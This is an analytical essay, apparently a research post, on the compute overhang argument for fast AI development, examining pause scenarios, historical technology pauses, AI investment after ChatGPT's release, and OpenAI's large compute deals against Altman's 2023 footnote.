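The commenter's estimate for chips was about 20 times too high, and the one for spending was too low. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Removing the effect of cheaper chips leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year, or 38 to 300 over three years, which raises the combined figure to between 2,400 and 19,000. But the paper measured the price of running models. Training may not have become cheaper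 as quickly, and sellers may have cut their margins, so I would treat the top of the range as a ceiling.

Better chips, which Sandberg worried about in 2010, add only half an order of magnitude in any version. At 49% a year, ten years of waiting would make computation about 54 times cheaper, but effective compute now grows by more than that in two years. Most of the feared jump would have to come from researchers who kept improving their methods and investors who kept raising their budgets while the law forbade the runs they were preparing for. The column of recent trends shows three years of normal growth arriving late, and it assumes complete catch-up.

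### Whether the inputs would keep growing

The commenter was replying to a post that disputes this assumption. Its author argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that goes into stronger AI. Chip companies would invest less in new designs and factories, investors would fund less research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of these inputs depend on earlier ones, so developers might need nearly as long to do the delayed work after a pause as they would have needed without one. A jump in capabilities would be much more likely if a pause held back only one input.

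The post's author adds that a jump would do harm only if developers could use up the backlog much faster than takeoff would have gone without a pause. Suppose takeoff would have lasted two years. If developers need two years to use up the backlog, nobody loses any of the valuable time near the end. They lose some of it only if they can use up the backlog in much less time, perhaps months.

The commenter answered that Nvidia had succeeded at selling gaming cards before it sold chips to AI laboratories, and that people would keep using existing models during a pause, so demand for chips to run them would continue to rise. The commenter also argued that students and engineers wouldn't leave the field unless they expected the ban to last for many years. Another participant took a position between the two. If governments stopped all AI research, this participant argued, only hardware would improve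 much. If they banned only the largest training runs, which this participant thought was the most anyone could hope for, about 90% of the overhang would remain.

I think the commenter now has the stronger argument about chips. In 2026 customers want more computing power for running models than suppliers can provide, so chipmakers would have plenty of buyers even if nobody could train a larger model. This was less obvious in 2023, when the author wrote most of the post.

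Algorithms are a harder case, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that these experiments are the only source of better algorithms. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows half as fast too. A ban that covered experiments as well as the largest runs would therefore build up little algorithmic progress for later, whereas a cap on the size of single runs would leave most experiments legal. The model excludes by assumption the scenario many people fear most, in which AI rapidly improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips.

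### Pauses in other technologies

If overhangs were common, there should be other technologies whose progress stopped for outside reasons and then jumped ahead. One researcher looked for them in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies, and found one fairly good example, the land speed record.

Drivers stopped setting land speed records in 1939 because of the war. Apart from one record in 1947, they made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could get one only after jet airliners entered service in 1958. The first jet-powered record car appeared in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite return to its pre-war trend, and it soon stalled again.

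No other case fitted as well. Progress in optical cables did pause and then return to trend, but it paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. After the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, which doesn't suggest that producers had suddenly become much more efficient. The researcher's explanation is partly that governments seldom lift a restriction completely, and when biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on certain genetic experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and staff, and not all of them come back.

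Readers of the search proposed naval treaties as a better parallel. The great powers agreed to limit their battleships after the First World War, but the agreement later collapsed. One reader counted American aircraft carriers, treating a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, and found that the fleet grew from 7.3 to 61.2 during the Second World War. Carrier aircraft had kept improving while shipyards built few ships. A naval historian replied that without the war, the United States wouldn't have had such a fleet in 1945, whether or not there had been treaties. The researcher then checked the tonnage of several navies and saw a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. The data were poor, and in places wrong by a factor of ten.

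These cases mildly favour resuming over catching up. They are weak evidence, though, because outside forces rarely stop a technology and then release it, and a search that turns up little may only reflect that. In the case of the land speed record, racing drivers were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. AI in 2026 is similar in that gaming and the running of existing models would keep the market for chips alive if governments banned large training runs.

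### Spending early and the other overhangs

Even if hurrying does use up idle compute, it might not slow takeoff, though Christiano thought it would. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an early 2023 post, he defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics said the method had made models more useful and so sped up the race. Christiano replied that if safety researchers held back such improvements and slowed the growth of training runs, the runs would grow faster later from a lower level of spending. He thought it significantly better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

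A developer that has spent less on its decisive run has more room to scale up quickly. If the most that anyone could raise in a hurry is $100 billion, a developer whose run cost $10 billion can scale up tenfold, while one whose run cost $1 billion can scale up a hundredfold. Christiano estimated that this effect, together with the shock when people realise they have underestimated AI, cancels most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding his method.

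The author of *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also expected early investment to soften takeoff, built a model to examine the idea, and found the opposite. The model treats capability as a sum:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff begins when the sum of growth in spending, hardware and software, measured in orders of magnitude, reaches a fixed level. If developers spend ten times more, they reach that level with one order of magnitude less progress in hardware and software, which leaves that progress to happen after takeoff begins. Software has the most room left to grow of the three, and that room can be used up fastest because a better method doesn't require anyone to build a factory. Early spending therefore shrinks the spending overhang but enlarges the hardware and software overhangs, and the larger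 software overhang is the more dangerous of the two.

In the model's baseline, takeoff peaks at 25.5 orders of magnitude a year. If developers use up the investment pool three times faster before takeoff, the peak rises to 28. The difference is much larger once the model includes the fact that a bigger training computer can run more copies of the finished AI, and those copies can work on better software. Faster early investment then raises the peak from 24 to 52. The author chose several inputs arbitrarily, describes the numbers as illustrative, and warns that the model may greatly overstate the effect of the extra copies. In OpenAI's favour, if timelines are long enough for spending to reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, early investment leaves the speed unchanged and gives researchers more time with capable models.

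Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff speeds, objected that the model treats the pool of possible investment as fixed. The world's spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so the gap between the compute used in the largest training run and the compute a developer could buy keeps widening while people wait. A developer that scales up quickly gives the gap less time to widen. The author accepted the point and offered to look for a correction.

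Davidson's objection restores some of the benefit of building AI sooner, but any model with a fixed threshold will still have a trade-off between the pools. That trade-off is a serious problem for Altman's footnote, which mentions only the compute overhang. Building AI sooner can leave less idle compute, as Altman said, and still produce a faster takeoff, because the first powerful system would arrive with more of the easy software improvements still undiscovered. It is unknown which effect is larger, and neither Christiano's example nor this model can settle it.

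### Chips that have finished training

The chips used to train a neural network can run many copies of it as soon as training ends, over a thousand if the estimate for GPT-4 is about right. Sandberg's gentle scenario assumed that the makers of the first human-level AI could run only a few copies. This problem would remain even if developers used every available chip.

By the formula at the start of this section, such a developer has no compute overhang, because its actual run was as large as the possible one. But it still has a new workforce of AI copies. Using more chips for training increases this kind of overhang, because a developer that puts 100 times as much compute into a run of the same length can typically run about ten times as many copies afterwards.

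The chips don't have to run AIs that do research, however. Customers and the team preparing the next model also want them. Copies of one AI tend to have similar ideas, and the model of early investment assumes that 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research. Newer ways of using AI also take more compute per task, because a model can work for hours or compare many attempts at an answer.

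That last change suggests another way to shrink the overhang. The model's author imagines a developer that gets human-level research in 2029 by using a weaker model in elaborate, wasteful ways, at a thousandfold premium. The developer could afford the equivalent of ten AI researchers. If it waited until 2030 for a better model, it could run 10,000 on the first day. The early version would give people some experience with automated research before there was much of it. This is a reason to use models intensively as soon as they exist, perhaps inside the company, but it gives little support to larger training runs.

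### Idle or scarce in 2026

There was a real stock of unused potential before ChatGPT. Second Thoughts describes an industry that made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, in factories that could switch to new designs without much trouble. Since the beginning of 2022 the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold, and by the article's figures it now doubles every seven months. (The two numbers don't quite match, since a thousandfold rise in a little over four years means a doubling about every five months. Growth may have slowed.)

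Now chips are scarce. The rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip that is about four years old, had been falling but has recently risen sharply. Demand has grown faster than supply as people use AI agents, which can work for hours on one request. Memory is scarce too, and one analyst expects AI to use more than half of the world's memory production this year and 69% next year. By 2030 AI may use most of the capacity for making advanced chips, and after that the AI industry could no longer grow by taking capacity from other products.

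A developer that wanted to scale up a hundredfold this winter couldn't find the chips, however much money it had. The rush has done what Altman's footnote predicted in the narrow sense that there is much less idle compute for a new AI to take over than in 2022. But a company that trained a much better AI researcher could take busy chips away from its customers overnight, and it would have far more of them to take than in 2022.

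Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of the gain. In it, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it moved all the customer compute into capability research, it would have 1.9 times as much compute for that research and, by the square-root rule, would advance about 38% faster. It would also lose its revenue from those customers, so it probably couldn't keep this up for long.

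## ChatGPT's release and the growth of AI investment

Critics of early release think ChatGPT is a large part of why investors paid for the chips that an AI company could now redirect to research. They can accept that the release taught the public something about AI. But they argue that it also showed investors how much money AI might make, and that the resulting investment paid for a far larger stock of chips, which any later breakthrough in algorithms can use. If they are right, ChatGPT enlarged the stock of chips that Altman hoped to keep small.

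### The months after 30 November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a low-key "research preview". Its business customers could already use the underlying model, GPT-3.5. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, about 13 million of them on an average day. They could not recall a consumer internet product that had grown faster.

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, according to news reports. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that OpenAI's competitors tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews, and that Google created a "green lane" to release products faster. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. Two weeks later Google and Microsoft presented rival chatbots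 within a day of each other.

Nvidia's sales took longer to rise. Its data-centre business sold $3.6 billion of equipment in the quarter to January 2023, $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $10.3 billion in the quarter to July. In the financial year that ended in January 2024, the data-centre business sold $47.5 billion of equipment, up from $15 billion the year before.

Some of what followed ChatGPT's release had other causes. In October 2022, a month before the release, news outlets reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks. Nvidia had announced its H100 chip in March 2022 and was already producing it when ChatGPT appeared, so its sales would have risen in 2023 anyway, though surely by less. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the big jump in Nvidia's sales. Google's haste is the easiest to attribute to ChatGPT, because the company's researchers had known for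 years what language models could do, but its managers hurried only when a rival's product became popular.

### Spending and chips, 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI chips. Their capital spending on buildings and equipment covers much besides AI, including Amazon's warehouses. The table compares this spending with the AI computing capacity sold worldwide, measured in millions of H100 chips or their equivalent.

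| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | New AI capacity (millions of H100s) | Total at year end (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $150 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | about $230 billion | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 9.4 | 15 |
| 2026 | up to $740 billion planned | about 24 | about 39 |

The spending figures up to 2024 are the sum of the four companies' purchases of property and equipment, as reported in their accounts. The 2025 total comes from Tom's Hardware (2026), and the 2026 total is the sum of the plans that Fortune listed in October, using the top of each range. Companies define capital spending differently and some include leased equipment, so the 2025 and 2026 totals may be a little high compared with the others. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* avoids this problem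 by applying one definition to all the filings. It also includes Oracle, and finds that spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025.

The chip columns are rougher. More than 15 million H100 equivalents had been sold by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity added per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The other entries in these columns are calculated from these three numbers. The earliest totals are too low because Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chip designers.

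The cloud companies' total spending did not rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and cut its spending by about $11 billion, which offset increases elsewhere. Sales of AI capacity still multiplied that year, so the companies evidently responded first by moving money they were already spending towards AI chips. Their budgets began to grow only in 2024.

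Yearly sales of AI capacity rose roughly a hundredfold between 2022 and 2026. Growth in the four companies' total spending accounts for a factor of about five. Computation per dollar, which Epoch AI found grew 49% a year, accounts for another five. The remaining factor of about four must come mostly from the rising share of budgets that goes to AI. A company can make this shift only once, because the share can't exceed 100%.

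John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, told CIO Dive that growth had been "particularly strong since ChatGPT was launched". The timing is consistent with this, but about two thirds of the roughly $1.7 trillion in the table falls in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies had paying customers whose demand could justify more chips. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. ChatGPT may have started the growth that led to this spending, but the later growth depended on better models.

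### How share prices reacted

Share prices offer a cleaner test of the release's effect, since they react within days and few investors expected the release to matter. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compares the share prices of American companies whose employees do work a chatbot could speed up with those of companies whose employees don't.

The researchers had one of OpenAI's models rate 19,265 work tasks by whether a tool like ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, either immediately or with extra software. They used these ratings to calculate an exposure score for each occupation, and millions of public employee profiles to estimate each company's mix of occupations. They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the share returns of the top and bottom groups, after adjusting for overall market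 movements.

In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies most exposed to generative AI outperformed shares in the least exposed by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. A later version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues puts the difference at 5% over the full two weeks. It kept growing for some weeks, exceeding 9% by the end of March 2023. The gap was about as large between companies in the same industry, so it did not just reflect gains by technology companies. Some industries lost, including finance and transport.

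OpenAI's customers had been using GPT-3.5 before November, so the release mainly increased the number of people who had seen the technology. Eisfeldt and colleagues give the best evidence that a release by itself can shift investors' expectations, but their result could partly reflect news about interest rates. The exposed companies tended to own few physical assets and to have high market values relative to what they owned. The share prices of such companies react strongly to interest-rate news, and investors were watching the Federal Reserve closely in that fortnight.

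More importantly for the argument about compute, the study measures the expected profits of companies that would use AI, few of which may build it. Higher expected profits for these companies are a reason to expect more spending on chips, but the study doesn't measure that spending. It also can't show whether a different product would have produced the same reaction a few months later.

### Habryka and Christiano on the cost of the release

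Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Paul Christiano argued about that counterfactual in January 2023, in the comments on Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. Christiano had written that training on human feedback mattered little to AI companies' earnings at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

Habryka replied that he was confused to read this right after ChatGPT's success. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of its success to training on human feedback, which he thought was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

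Christiano accepted neither step. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary people, and because the public hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He thought the public would have noticed sooner or later anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. In his view, it was reasonable to call the release a really destructive decision, but not to credit it with $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have invested. Crediting every important event this way (Google's research, Microsoft's willingness to invest, OpenAI's very existence) would add up to far more than the total investment. He preferred to ask how many dollars of investment the release had brought forward, and by how much time.

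Habryka then explained where his figure came from. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that such totals vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation to how well products do:

variation due to products = ($200 billion to $500 billion) × 50% × 50% = $50 billion to $125 billion

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka defined investment so broadly, and was "probably happy to agree" that $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5% on that total. He estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that the release brought AGI forward by one to four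 weeks.

Habryka himself estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go toward AGI much more directly than the average dollar spent on AI, and would be perhaps three to five times as effective. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He worried more about the number of competitors than about the lost weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and that regulation would be harder if both were committed to AI. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

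One reader disputed the starting total. The reader calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in 2023, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person. The reader thought a combined $50 billion was more likely, which would make Habryka's $10 billion a 20% increase.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the human feedback work. Christiano thought the team under John Schulman, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully enough. In February Habryka pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained with human feedback and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Christiano thought Microsoft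 had trained it poorly. When the UBS figures came out the same month, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

Long after writing the post, Christiano added a footnote, partly in reaction to Habryka's comments. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He didn't consider bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week a major downside.

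### What later spending implies for the two estimates

Habryka's $10 billion looks small next to later spending. Compared with 2022, the four cloud companies spent about $80 billion more in 2024 and $260 billion more in 2025, and they planned to spend up to $590 billion more in 2026. If ChatGPT caused only about 1% of that extra spending, it would account for Habryka's whole sum. But Habryka was estimating an early effect, and Christiano's question about timing matters more as the sums grow.

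If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have gotten everyone's attention anyway, ChatGPT moved AI spending forward by the 15 weeks between the two releases. Spending now grows by about 80% a year, so a 15-week shift makes the 2026 total about $115 billion higher than it would otherwise have been. Even a four-week shift, the top of Christiano's range, adds about $33 billion. A short shift can therefore add very large sums, so the boom doesn't show that Habryka was right about the number of weeks.

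Powerful AI wouldn't necessarily arrive 15 weeks sooner, because researchers still need time to train and to find better methods. Christiano thought that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by about half a year. At that rate, 15 weeks would become seven or eight, which is above his own estimate and at the low end of Habryka's. The speedup from ChatGPT would be larger if, without it, OpenAI would have sold GPT-4 only to programmers, as it first did with GPT-3, and the public would have kept underestimating AI for another year or two. It would be smaller if another company would have launched a good chatbot in early 2023.

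It is easy to imagine a chatbot launching later than ChatGPT did, since Anthropic already had one. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), kept it for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. The researchers at CSET judged that Anthropic, by giving up possible revenue, had made its commitment to safety more credible and had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

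### What OpenAI's forecasters expected

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI studied "acceleration risk", the risk that the launch would speed up the AI race. It asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch might affect the pace of the race. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

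OpenAI didn't wait the further six months. It had already spent six months on safety work and testing since the model was ready, partly because of the danger of acceleration. It called its forecasting method experimental and didn't publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so their prediction indicates the direction of the effect but little more. OpenAI also doubted that quieter publicity would do much, because it had learned from recent launches that discretion has limited effect when a new ability is easy for anyone to use. ChatGPT fits that description. If quiet launches don't work, delay is the more useful of the two measures, and it conflicts more directly with a policy of early release.

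The passage is also hard to reconcile with Altman's footnote, published 18 days earlier, in which he gave short timelines as a reason to expect a safer takeoff. The system card lists "accelerated AI timelines" among the developments that "heighten societal risks". Both could be right if haste is harmful when it comes from a race and helpful when careful developers choose it. But that distinction doesn't resolve the conflict over compute, because a chip is equally useful to a later AI whatever the motive for buying it.

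### Whether the boom used up the room to spend

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that the boom has already used up money that could otherwise have been spent all at once. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. If AI had stayed obscure until a much stronger model appeared, that cash would still have been available to spend on it. Instead, companies began spending while models still made silly mistakes, which leaves less money for a sudden increase later.

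According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build more. By October, the five companies had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That sum includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Some of the construction is for OpenAI, which by then was also planning its own data centres.

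Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) gives capital spending of $127 billion for the largest cloud operators in the second quarter of 2025, up 72% in a year, while their revenue was $720 billion and had been growing by about 10% a year. If both rates continued, spending would exceed the companies' entire revenue by the middle of 2029:

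$127 billion × 1.72⁴ ≈ $1,110 billion, against $720 billion × 1.10⁴ ≈ $1,050 billion

A reader of Epoch AI's figures thinks the spending is justified. The reader expects the three largest cloud businesses to reach about $585 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2027 and keep 35% of it as profit, or about $615 billion over three years. That would cover only one of the three years of spending at $615 billion a year. Unless revenue grows much faster than the reader assumes, the companies are close to what they can afford.

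AI spending worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a further tenfold rise would take about a third of US economic output. On spending alone, defenders of early release have a strong case, because nobody can now increase spending a hundredfold or more, as a rich company could in 2020.

Yet the timing of the spending weakens the claim that it happened while models were weak. Budgets didn't rise in 2023, and most of the money was spent in 2025 and 2026, when models could already work for hours at a time. Developers could also scale up without new investment. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and expects them to take a much larger share within a few years, so one of them could grow quickly by renting or buying what others now use. According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from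 63% at the start of 2024, and a merger or a government order could direct much of it to one project.

As companies spend more on AI, they have less room to increase spending further, but the money also buys hardware and pays for factories that make more. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, limited AI chip production in 2025. Because demand is so strong, suppliers respond to such shortages by building capacity. One critic wrote in an online discussion that the case for hurrying to avoid an overhang was already tenuous and had become almost indefensible now that AI's progress had so accelerated chip manufacture. Another participant replied that everyone had been deep in an overhang for some time anyway, since learning algorithms are so inefficient that better ones could do far more with existing chips.

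Spending by the four large companies rose about fivefold from 2022 to 2026, so the boom used up well under one order of magnitude of their total budgets, though much more of what they could shift towards AI. The world's stock of AI compute rose roughly a hundredfold over the same period. A sudden leap that depends on raising money has therefore become much less likely, but one that depends on better software would now have far more hardware to run on. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold.

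Not all of this growth can be attributed to ChatGPT's release. If the release moved the boom forward by 15 weeks, it raised the stock of AI hardware at any given date by around 30%, assuming new capacity grows at its current rate of 2.5-fold a year. That would make the critics' objection weaker than the total growth suggests, but it would weaken the defence of the release equally, because the release would have used up only 15 weeks' worth of the room for spending to grow. Anyone who credits the release with removing a large overhang must therefore accept that it caused much of the boom and is responsible for much of the extra hardware.

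A crash in AI investment could bring back part of the old overhang problem. S&P Global describes an investment cycle in which companies spend less for a while once the next project no longer earns more than its financing costs. Data centre owners would then rent out their existing capacity cheaply or leave some of it idle. Anyone who found a much better algorithm at that point could get a very large amount of compute at once, as in Sandberg's second case. The risk would be greatest soon after the crash, because chips age quickly and fewer new ones would replace them.

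## OpenAI's pursuit of compute after calling for limits

OpenAI was also one of the biggest customers in the boom that followed ChatGPT. In 2023 it had twice suggested that AI developers might one day need to limit their growth, but from 2024 on it sought chips and data centres on a larger scale than any AI developer had before.

### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI first suggested a limit in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay whose footnote mentions the compute overhang. The company wrote that "at some point" it might be important for the developers of the most advanced systems to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to build new models. This commits OpenAI to very little, because it gives no date or trigger and depends on an agreement among developers. The limit would also cover only compute for building new models, so a company could respect it and still buy any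 number of chips to serve its customers.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went somewhat further. They thought AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years, and they wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, major governments could set up a joint project, or developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grows each year. A new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would back the agreement, and tracking compute and energy use would help it do so.

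A cap on capability is broader than a cap on training compute because it also covers gains from better algorithms, but neither would limit how many chips anyone could make or buy. The three founders said they didn't propose stopping altogether because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year, more and more groups are trying to build it, and even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. Sandberg's argument about hardware overhang also starts from this falling cost.

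### From reported trillions to signed contracts

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The upper figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, had spent about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Altman told his critics that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail.

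The later sums are better established, though some much more so than others. In January 2025 Altman and several partners announced Stargate, a venture that pledged $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That autumn OpenAI agreed with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to deploy 26 gigawatts of their chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the industry measures data centres by the power they draw. Nenni reports in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion* that analysts at Citi thought this would cost more than $1 trillion within five years. UnHerd put the expected value of the AMD deal alone at $200 billion.

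| Date | Plan or deal | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Talks about chip factories | up to $7 trillion | Press report |
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion | Pledge |
| By autumn 2025 | Stargate's first sites | over $400 billion, 7 gigawatts | Announced, over three years |
| Autumn 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom chips | 26 gigawatts | Announced, partly conditional |
| Autumn 2025 | Computing from Oracle | $300 billion | Signed |
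| October 2025 | Computing from Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed |
| August 2026 | Data centre campus in Ohio | 10 gigawatts | Signed, first part due in 2028 |
| November 2026 | AMD chips from TensorWave | 0.457 gigawatts | Signed, for six years |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some commitments twice. Oracle's contract is part of Stargate, and some of the Nvidia chips may go into buildings that Oracle runs. The figure for Stargate's sites comes from *OpenAI shows us the money*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tallied the announcements. A commenter on the post noted that Nvidia's promised investment depended on each additional gigawatt OpenAI installed.

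Altman's goals went well beyond this. He wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and according to Blue Spoon Consulting's *What Hath Sam Wrought?*, he told employees that the long-term goal was 250 gigawatts by 2033. That would cost over $10 trillion at today's prices.

The most recent count of OpenAI's signed contracts is $730 billion in November 2026, from a small newsletter, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That is about half of the $1.4 trillion that a podcast host asked Altman about, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*. Even the lower figure may overstate what the company must buy, because the newsletter counts contracts at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits, and found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

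OpenAI's operating capacity is smaller still. The company said in January 2026 that its available compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. It expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026), so the signed contracts are worth almost 15 years of spending at that rate. Other companies own nearly all the equipment. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no debt in June and had spent only $46 million on capital equipment in a quarter. OpenAI's suppliers borrow and build, relying on its promise to rent.

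The Ohio campus shows how far into the future these promises extend. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for a site that SB Energy will build and own, next to a new $33 billion power plant. The first 0.8 gigawatts should open in 2028, and construction will run through 2032.

### The charge of inconsistency

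Within a day of the $7 trillion report, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that Altman was trying to multiply the supply of compute less than a year after arguing that a smaller compute overhang makes takeoff slower and safer. Lovely called increasing the supply probably the purest way to boost AI capabilities, because cheaper compute speeds up progress without necessarily adding any understanding. He wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear that from Altman himself.

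Mowshowitz thought the chip plan destroyed the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. He argued that a company can't credibly claim it must hurry because idle hardware is dangerous while also trying to increase investment in hardware by orders of magnitude.

Scott Alexander explained the contradiction in *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, on Astral Codex Ten. If developers always build the strongest AI that existing chips allow, AI can improve only about as fast as the chip supply, which normally grows slowly. A giant leap in supply would remove that limit. Alexander also estimated that training GPT-4 had used about one two-thousandth of the capacity of all the world's computers for six months. Most of those computers were useless for training, but judging by this estimate, developers in 2024 probably still had plenty of room to grow on existing hardware. Alexander preferred that Altman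 not get the money and that chip capacity grow piecemeal over decades, which would leave more time to prepare. He concluded that OpenAI sincerely cared about safety, but only as far as that was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

In an online discussion of Lovely's argument, one participant offered two thought experiments. If the next century's technical and economic progress all happened overnight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last about a day. If everyone hibernated for 20 years and then resumed where they had stopped, takeoff would be just as fast as without the sleep. So speeding things up can make takeoff faster and delay can leave its speed unchanged, depending on which inputs people speed up. Anyone who believes that the limited number of chips is the main thing holding back dangerous AI should therefore want to speed up everything else first and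 chips last.

The footnote had puzzled some readers even before the chip plans. One of them pointed out in a 2023 discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that developers could still greatly increase the compute they used, so if AGI came very soon, there would be a lot of room to scale up and the overhang would be large. Another reader thought Altman meant a delay of perhaps ten years in which hardware improved so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This second reading makes more sense of the footnote, but it means the danger comes from cheap and plentiful chips, and a project to produce them brings that danger closer.

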